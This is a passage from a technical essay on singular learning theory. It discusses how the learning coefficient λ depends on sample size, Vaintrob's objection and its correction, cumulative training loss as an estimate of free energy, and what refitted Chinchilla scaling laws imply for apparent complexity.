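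Resolution can matter a lot even for a network that is tiny by current standards. The recurrent network has a capacity of about 5,800, but at nβ = 30 the sampling estimator can return at most a few hundred.

*Learning Capacity* also connects the result to a bound on test error. The bound's effective dimension counts the directions whose curvature is above a threshold, much as the Bayesian learner did in the linear regression example. With a prior variance of one, raising the sample size from 30 to 10^13 lowers the threshold from 0.017 to 5 × 10^-14. How much the complexity grows depends on how many directions have curvatures between those two values.

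### Vaintrob's objection

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (SLT is singular learning theory), Dmitry Vaintrob argues that the growth can continue past any realistic amount of data. He accepts that the free-energy formula is exact for a fixed network in the limit of infinite data. But networks have many parameters, and in the worst case the sample size needed to approach this limit grows exponentially with some power of their number. He concedes that such worst cases often don't occur in practice, so the argument needs examples.

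In one example, a network is trained to write a matrix as a product of two smaller ones. The theory gives a simple prediction if some of the matrix's singular values are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In trained networks, the singular values instead fall off gradually, with the i-th proportional to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5. The i-th value starts to add to the measured complexity when the sample size, nβ, exceeds about i^(2α). At α = 0.5, a measurement at nβ = 30 would include about 30 singular values, and one at nβ = 1,000 would include about 1,000. Because there is no gap between large and small singular values, the measured complexity keeps rising with nβ until all of them are included.

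His most detailed example is in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*. A network with one input, 128 hidden tanh units and no biases has to output zero for every input. It has 256 parameters, two weights a_i and b_i per unit, and its output is the sum of a_i tanh(b_i x). The inputs x are normally distributed with variance one.

Vaintrob expands the network's output in Hermite polynomials, a family of increasingly wiggly curves suited to such inputs. The loss is the sum of the squared coefficients. Because tanh is very smooth, the squared coefficients fall quickly, roughly as e^(−π√k) for the k-th polynomial when the weights b_i are at most one. A polynomial whose squared coefficient is far below 1/n has no effect on the posterior at sample size n, so only those with k below about (log n/π)² matter. If each of these adds a fixed amount to λ, the measured λ grows as (log n)² and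 the free energy as (log n)³, whereas in the theory's limiting formula the free energy grows as log n.

Vaintrob sampled the network at a range of temperatures, and the measured λ followed the quadratic law. He cautions that the experiment may be flawed because low-temperature sampling is notoriously unreliable. The quadratic law is a conjecture, although he says the corresponding upper bound on measured λ is easy to prove.

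Vaintrob took the limiting λ to be 64, half the number of hidden units. Reaching that value would require 128 polynomials. Since tanh is an odd function, only odd k contribute, so k would have to reach about 256 and n about 10^22. He concluded that the true singular structure only appears at astronomically large sample sizes.

### The correction

The value of 64 was wrong. Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne who works on singular learning theory, pointed out in a comment that the limiting coefficient is much smaller, and Watanabe wrote to Vaintrob with the same correction. A volume argument shows by how much. If every b_i is small, tanh(b_i x) is close to the first few terms of its power series, and the output nearly vanishes as soon as a few weighted sums of the a_i do. Making the b_i small uses up volume, but it reduces the number of sums that have to vanish.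 With J sums, the balance gives

λ ≤ (128 + J² + J) / (4J + 2)

which is lowest at J = 11, where it is about 5.7.

Vaintrob accepted the correction. He said the paper Watanabe had sent him gave only an upper bound, and that he had since worked out a rough lower bound of the same order. But he argued that the basic problem remained, because the free energy stays far below the limiting formula until the sample size is very large.

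For the network in his example, this reply is less convincing than the original argument. Eleven odd polynomials, with k up to about 22, are enough to account for a λ of 5.7, and they matter once n exceeds roughly three million. The mode count therefore rules out the limit only below three million samples, which the reference run would pass in its first step. The count gives only a minimum, so the limit may still need much more data. The argument is more convincing for wider networks. The bound on λ grows as half the square root of the width, and at a width of about 2,000 the minimum sample size is around 10^13.

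Gerraty also questioned Vaintrob's claim that the effect holds for any analytic activation function. Gerraty replied that in a two-layer linear network followed by a softmax (the function that turns outputs into probabilities), the limiting λ does not depend on the width. The same argument then gives a required sample size that is constant in the width instead of exponential, and probably a similar one for ReLU units. Vaintrob agreed about linear networks. The gap between measured and limiting λ therefore depends on the architecture, and nobody has calculated it for a transformer.

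Vaintrob regards the free energy and the measured λ as well-founded at any finite sample size. He objects to interpreting the measured value as a property of a singularity, which would mean the value doesn't depend on the resolution. He doesn't think Chen and Murfet's mode theory answers this objection, because it still explains λ by the geometry of a loss, only with a simplified data distribution.

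### From measured λ to a complexity term

If λ(q) were constant, the choice of nβ would not matter. One could measure λ at nβ = 30 and multiply by 29.9, the logarithm of the reference run's token count, to get the complexity term. If λ(q) changes with q, the complexity term is the integral of λ(q)/q, which is the area under a plot of measured λ against log nβ. Vaintrob makes the same point in a footnote.

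Under his quadratic law, λ(q) is c(log q)² for a constant c. At nβ = 30 this is 11.6c, and multiplying by 29.9 gives a complexity term of about 350c. The correct value is the integral up to 10^13, which is c(29.9)³/3, or about 8,900c, 26 times as large. Measuring λ at the full resolution of 10^13 instead gives 896c, and multiplying that by 29.9 overstates the complexity term threefold.

Using the wrong sample size can also reverse a comparison between two solutions. Suppose both have equal loss and a prior of variance one on each weight. The sharp solution has 100 directions with a curvature of one, and the broad solution has 10,000 directions with a curvature of 10^-6. All other directions are completely flat. The complexity term is half the sum of log(1 + nh) over the directions, where n is the sample size and h is the curvature in each direction.

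| Sample size or nβ | Measured λ, sharp | Measured λ, broad | Complexity term, sharp (nats) | Complexity term, broad (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 48 | 0.15 | 172 | 0.15 |
| 10^6 | 50 | 2,500 | 691 | 3,470 |
| 10^13 | 50 | 5,000 | 1,500 | 80,600 |

The broad solution looks much simpler at nβ = 30, but a posterior favors the sharp solution at every sample size above about 125,000. The number of optimizer steps and the number of tokens in the reference run both exceed that threshold. The equal-loss rule, under which the preferred solution does not depend on N_eff, holds only if Δλ has the same sign at all the resolutions that contribute to the integral.

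This affects how far one can trust explanations of training that rely on measured λ. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters to solve regression problems drawn from a fixed set of tasks. At intermediate numbers of tasks, the networks first approached a method that works on any task, then moved to a more accurate solution that relied on memorising the fixed set. Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity that shifts during training, and they support it by measuring λ for the competing solutions. The measurements are evidence about which solution is more complex at the sampler's resolution. Predicting when the switch should happen would require λ at every resolution up to N_eff, as well as N_eff itself.

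Researchers could fill in part of the curve by repeating the measurement at increasing values of nβ. If the estimate of 5nβ tokens is right, a sampler at nβ = 10^6 needs about five million tokens to become independent of its starting point in the sharpest directions, which is feasible. In a network where other directions are a million times flatter, the sampler would need 5 × 10^12 tokens to explore those as well, half as many as the reference run trained on.

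## Cumulative training loss as a direct estimate of free energy

Every estimate so far has needed a value for n, N_eff or nβ. The free energy of a whole run can be estimated without them, because it is a sum of prediction losses, and a single-pass training run records something close to those losses.

### The free energy as a running total

The chain rule, which split a document's loss into the losses on its tokens, splits the free energy in the same way:

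F_n = −log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(x_n | x₁, …, x_(n−1))

where p is the Bayesian learner's prediction, averaged over its current posterior. Each term is the loss on a new observation before the learner updates on it. In the earlier coin example, the learner's loss was 0.36 nats on the first toss and 0.108 on the tenth, close to the 0.105 of the better setting. The ten losses add up to 1.74 nats, the free energy found before.

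An optimizer computes the loss on each batch before it updates the weights. In a single pass, the network has not yet trained on that batch, so the training loss is also a loss on new data. The sum of these losses is the length of a code for the training data, because an ideal compression program uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which it gives probability p. If a sender and a receiver start with the same untrained network, the sender can encode each batch with the current weights, the receiver can decode it, and both can then make the same update, so they never need to transmit the weights.

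*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces this procedure to the statistician Philip Dawid, who in 1984 proposed basing statistics on sequential prediction. He called the approach prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential".

Cumulative training loss differs from the Bayesian sum because the network predicts a whole batch before learning anything from it. In the reference run, the first batch adds about 115 million nats to the cumulative loss if the untrained network guesses uniformly. A learner that updated after every token would learn to predict common words long before the ten-millionth token.

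### Code lengths for deep networks

In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) measured this code length for image classifiers. The sender and receiver both have the images, so the sender transmits only the labels. The sender encodes the first few labels with a uniform code. At chosen points, both sides retrain the network on all the labels sent so far, and the sender uses it to encode the next block.

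The table gives code lengths in thousands of bits for 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) and 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR10). The two rows for stored weights leave out the bits needed to encode the labels.

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess over ten classes | 199 | 166 |
| Weights stored as 32-bit numbers | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Weights after network compression | over 400 | over 14,000 |
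| Variational code | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential code | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The variational code uses an approximate posterior to describe the weights only as precisely as needed to encode the labels, and its length is an upper bound on the Bayesian free energy. For regular models whose assumptions hold, the Bayesian and prequential codes both approach nH + (d/2) log n, where H is the loss of the true distribution. This is the free-energy formula with λ = d/2, so Blier and Ollivier had no obvious reason to expect the prequential code to be so much shorter. They suggest that the variational approximation is poor, or that the exact Bayesian code is itself longer than the prequential one. In the second case, the cumulative loss of a trained network can be lower than the free energy it is supposed to estimate.

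These totals give an upper limit on λ. The MNIST code is about 2,840 nats long. If that length equals the free energy and the formula's smaller terms are negligible, λ log n is at most 2,840, because the other term, the loss of the best solution, is never negative. Since log 60,000 = 11.0, λ is at most about 260. The same calculation for CIFAR10 gives a limit of 2,900. *Learning Capacity* estimated 231 ± 204 for a convolutional network on digits and 4,571 ± 1,700 for one on photographs. The second estimate is about one standard error above the limit. Still, the two methods agree on the order of magnitude, although they share almost no steps.

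Losses on the earliest data can dominate the cumulative loss. On CIFAR10, the best network predicted new labels better than a uniform guess after 1,000 images, but its cumulative code was longer than the uniform code until 5,000. A large network can overfit its first few examples, and its cumulative loss then takes a long time to recover. Blier and Ollivier reduced this lag by switching between models as the data grew.

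### Training speed and marginal likelihood

Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, asked when a network's training losses can substitute for the Bayesian ones. The free energy is the negative log of the marginal likelihood, which statisticians use to choose between models. A model that needs few examples to predict well has low losses early, and therefore a low total loss.

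A trained network is one setting of the weights, whereas the Bayesian prediction averages over the posterior. Lyle and colleagues proved that if each loss comes from a single random draw from the posterior, the expected total is higher than the free energy. The gap is the sum of how far each observation moves the posterior. In a regular model, the n-th observation moves it by about d/(2n) nats, so the gap grows to (d/2) log n, which is as large as the complexity term and would double the apparent complexity. Averaging the predictions of several draws narrows the gap.

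For linear models, gradient descent produces an exact posterior sample if it starts from a random sample of the prior and trains to convergence on the data seen so far. The same holds for infinitely wide networks under a modified training procedure. For ordinary networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, Lyle and colleagues only conjecture that the training losses play a similar role.

Their experiments started with cases where they could compute the marginal likelihood exactly. In one, a linear model could use up to 30 inputs, 15 of which carried information about the target. The exact marginal likelihood and all the estimates from sampled losses ranked the model that used exactly those 15 highest. On handwritten digits, the estimate ranked an infinitely wide convolutional network above a fully connected one.

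Lyle and colleagues then trained fully connected and convolutional networks of various sizes on Fashion-MNIST, a set of images of clothing. The sum of a network's training losses correlated strongly with its test loss. When a final layer learned to combine the networks' outputs, it gave larger weights to the networks with lower test loss. Inside a single network, groups of units that predicted the classes better throughout training ended up with larger weights. This fits the idea that gradient descent performs a rough kind of model selection. But they report the correlations as plots without coefficients, and they trained to convergence, presumably with several passes over the data. After the first pass, the training loss no longer measures prediction of new data.

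"Training speed" can also mislead if it means the number of steps to reach a given loss, because the free energy depends on the whole loss curve, including the start. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports the objection that a model can take more steps to converge than another and still have the higher marginal likelihood because its first predictions were better.

### An excess of λ/n adds up to λ log n

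The earlier result that a Bayesian learner's loss exceeds the best solution's by λ/n follows from this sum, because n L(w₀) + λ log n grows by about L(w₀) + λ/n with each new observation. These excesses add up to about λ log n, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is close to log n.

λ can therefore be estimated from a learning curve. Multiplying the excess loss by the number of tokens, n, gives an apparent λ, which stays constant as n grows if the formula describes the run.

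The excess loss of 0.025 nats per token calculated earlier for a regular model is an upper limit at the end of the reference run, because λ is at most half the number of parameters. The limit is too loose to be useful early in the run. After 10^10 tokens, it allows an excess of 25 nats per token, which is more than the loss of a uniform guess. If λ were at its maximum, the excess loss could not follow λ/n before about 2,000 steps.

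### What scaling laws give instead

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final loss as the sum of a fixed floor, a term that shrinks as parameters increase, and a term that shrinks as tokens increase. This became known as the Chinchilla law, after the model they then trained. The first two terms are the loss that a model of a given size would reach with unlimited data, so the third is the excess loss.

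Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published figure and found that the 2022 coefficients fitted them badly. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the fitting error over runs instead of summing it, and their optimizer stopped too early as a result. Rounding in the published paper made the fit worse. The refitted law is

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / P^0.3478 + 2085.43 / n^0.3658

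where P is the number of parameters and n the number of tokens. The 2022 version of the last term was 410.7 / n^0.2849. In the table, the first two rows are within the range of the original runs and the last two are extrapolations.

| Tokens n | Excess loss, 2022 fit (nats) | Excess loss, 2024 refit (nats) | Apparent λ, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 4.6 × 10^9 |
| 10^11 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.0 × 10^10 |
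| 10^12 | 0.16 | 0.085 | 8.5 × 10^10 |
| 10^13 | 0.081 | 0.037 | 3.7 × 10^11 |

The apparent λ grows by a factor of 4.3 for every tenfold increase in data instead of staying constant. In the refit, the excess at the end of the reference run is 0.037 nats, above the maximum of 0.025 that the λ/n formula allows.

Because the apparent λ grows with n, one has to compute the complexity term by summing λ(n)/n over the whole range of n, as with a measured λ that changes with nβ. Summing the refitted excess over the 10^13 tokens gives 5.8 × 10^11 nats, about 3% of the run's total loss. Multiplying the final apparent λ by log n would give 1.1 × 10^13 nats, about 19 times too much.

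A learning curve that falls as a small power of n doesn't by itself show that gradient descent wastes data. In linear regression, a Bayesian learner fits the directions whose curvature is above 1/n. If the curvature of the i-th direction falls as i^−1.6, the number of fitted directions grows roughly as n^0.63, as the apparent λ does. A Bayesian learner that used every token fully could therefore have the same learning curve, as long as it still had new directions to fit. By contrast, under Vaintrob's quadratic law, λ would grow by only 17% between 10^12 and 10^13 tokens.

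### The unknown floor

Computing the excess loss requires knowing the floor, which is the loss of the best attainable solution, and nobody knows it for a language model. Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.03 for their estimate of the floor, and the 2022 estimate was 0.12 lower. At 10^13 tokens, an error of 0.03 in the floor shifts the apparent λ computed from the observed loss by 3 × 10^11, almost as much as that λ itself.

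Other work confirms that the floor is hard to estimate. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the losses of six Pythia models and found that leaving out the floor changed the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) searched four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, for other coefficients that fit at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When these fits were extrapolated beyond the largest run, the estimated computing power needed to reach the same loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the law's recommended split of computing power between parameters and tokens is robust, but that split doesn't depend on the floor.

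The final loss of the run can be used in place of the floor. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) estimates a trained model's description length as the area between its learning curve and its asymptotic loss, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) measures the area above the final loss. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) defines a similar quantity, the regret, as the prequential code length minus the final model's code length for the same data. The area above the final loss leaves out part of the complexity term, and the size of that part depends on the shape of the curve. With an excess of λ/n, the area is λ(log n − 1), which leaves out 3% of the complexity term at 10^13 tokens. With the refitted power law, it leaves out 63%.

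*From Entropy to Epiplexity* also gives two reasons why the area isn't a rigorous description length. Each of the two code lengths is only an upper bound on the shortest possible one, so their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The argument shows that a short program for the model exists, but not that it runs in a reasonable time. A stricter method has a sender transmit synthetic text from a teacher network to train a student, and counts only the bits needed to correct the student's predictions. The area estimate was typically several times larger than the estimate from this method, although the two ranked data sets similarly.

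The slope of the learning curve doesn't depend on the floor. *Learning Capacity* measured −n² times the slope of the loss, which equals λ if the excess is λ/n. For the refitted law, this quantity is 0.366 times the apparent λ, or 7.2 × 10^9 at 10^11 tokens.

A network with a billion parameters has a λ of at most 5 × 10^8, which is 14 times smaller than the slope implies. This network size and token count are both within the range of the Chinchilla runs. If λ/n described the excess with n replaced by a smaller sample size, that sample size could be at most 7% of the tokens. The same calculation gives no limit for the reference run, because the slope there implies a λ of 1.3 × 10^11, below the maximum of 2.5 × 10^11.

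The 7% may not be due to gradient descent. Dependence within documents also raises a Bayesian learner's excess loss, by the design effect. A correlation of about 0.0013 between the scores in a sequence of 10^4 tokens would account for a factor of 14. A prior poorly suited to the text could also keep a learner above the λ/n curve until it had seen enough data.

The calculation also depends on the form of the law. In the Chinchilla form, the excess loss at a given n is the same for a model of any size, which is hard to reconcile with a λ limited by the number of parameters. The law that Kaplan and colleagues proposed in 2020 has the form

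loss = (u + v/n)^c

where u shrinks as the model grows, and v and c are constants. While v/n is much larger than u, the loss falls as n^−c, a slow power. Once v/n is much smaller than u, the excess becomes c v u^(c−1)/n. A model of fixed size then approaches its limit as 1/n, as singular learning theory predicts, and its apparent λ levels off.

*Skaling* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla form and a law that couples model size and data to the same full grid of runs. The Chinchilla form's errors were about three times as large as the coupled law's when extrapolating to bigger models, and about twice as large when extrapolating to more data. This casts doubt on the size-independent excess, but it does not establish a 1/n tail, because a coupled law can have other exponents. The exponent also varies with the training text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*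 (2026) fitted a data exponent of 0.874 on Cosmopedia, a corpus of synthetic textbooks and articles. With that exponent, the apparent λ would grow by only a third for every tenfold increase in data.

### Where the total departs from the free energy

Scaling laws describe the final losses of separate runs, each with its own learning-rate schedule. In the middle of one long run, the learning rate is still high and gradient noise raises the loss, so the run's cumulative loss is larger than the total computed from the scaling law. Retraining from scratch at every doubling of the data, as Blier and Ollivier do, would roughly double the compute. For the refitted law, the total excess loss would be only about 15% higher than with retraining after every token.

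The optimizer's settings also affect the loss by more than the theory's entire complexity term. *Power Lines* trained a 610-million-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter at several batch sizes, tuning the weight decay for each. The final loss was 2.563 nats at the best batch size and 2.891 at the largest. This 0.33-nat difference is 13 times the largest excess that λ/n allows at this ratio of tokens to parameters. A Bayesian learner has no batch size, so none of the difference can reflect the complexity of the solution. The theorems on averaged single-pass gradient descent do give an excess of d/(2n), but they assume a regular model and far more data per parameter.

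Changes in the data mixture during training also break the relation between cumulative loss and λ. The total is still a valid code length for the text in the order the network read it, but the lowest achievable loss shifts with each change in the mixture, so part of any rise or fall in the loss comes from the text rather than from learning.

The total also covers the whole run, whereas the crossover condition compares two solutions. If training starts with a simple solution and later moves to a complex one, the total combines the early losses of the first with the late losses of the second. Getting a separate total for each solution would require two runs over the same tokens in the same order, each confined to one solution. A difference of Δλ = 10^6 would make the totals differ by about 30 million nats. But if one run's loss were 0.01 nats per token higher for only 1,000 steps, perhaps because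 of a different warm-up, that would add 100 million nats to its total.

The chain rule can reduce this problem because it assigns a separate term to each token. To study a mechanism that matters on one source of text, one can add up the training losses on that source alone and subtract the finished network's losses on the same tokens. Suppose the source supplies 10^7 tokens and the mechanism has a λ of 1,000. A Bayesian learner's excess loss on those tokens would total about 16,000 nats. If the two losses typically differed by one nat per token, the random error would be about 3,000 nats over the source, small enough for the mechanism's effect to be detectable, compared with about three million nats over the whole run.
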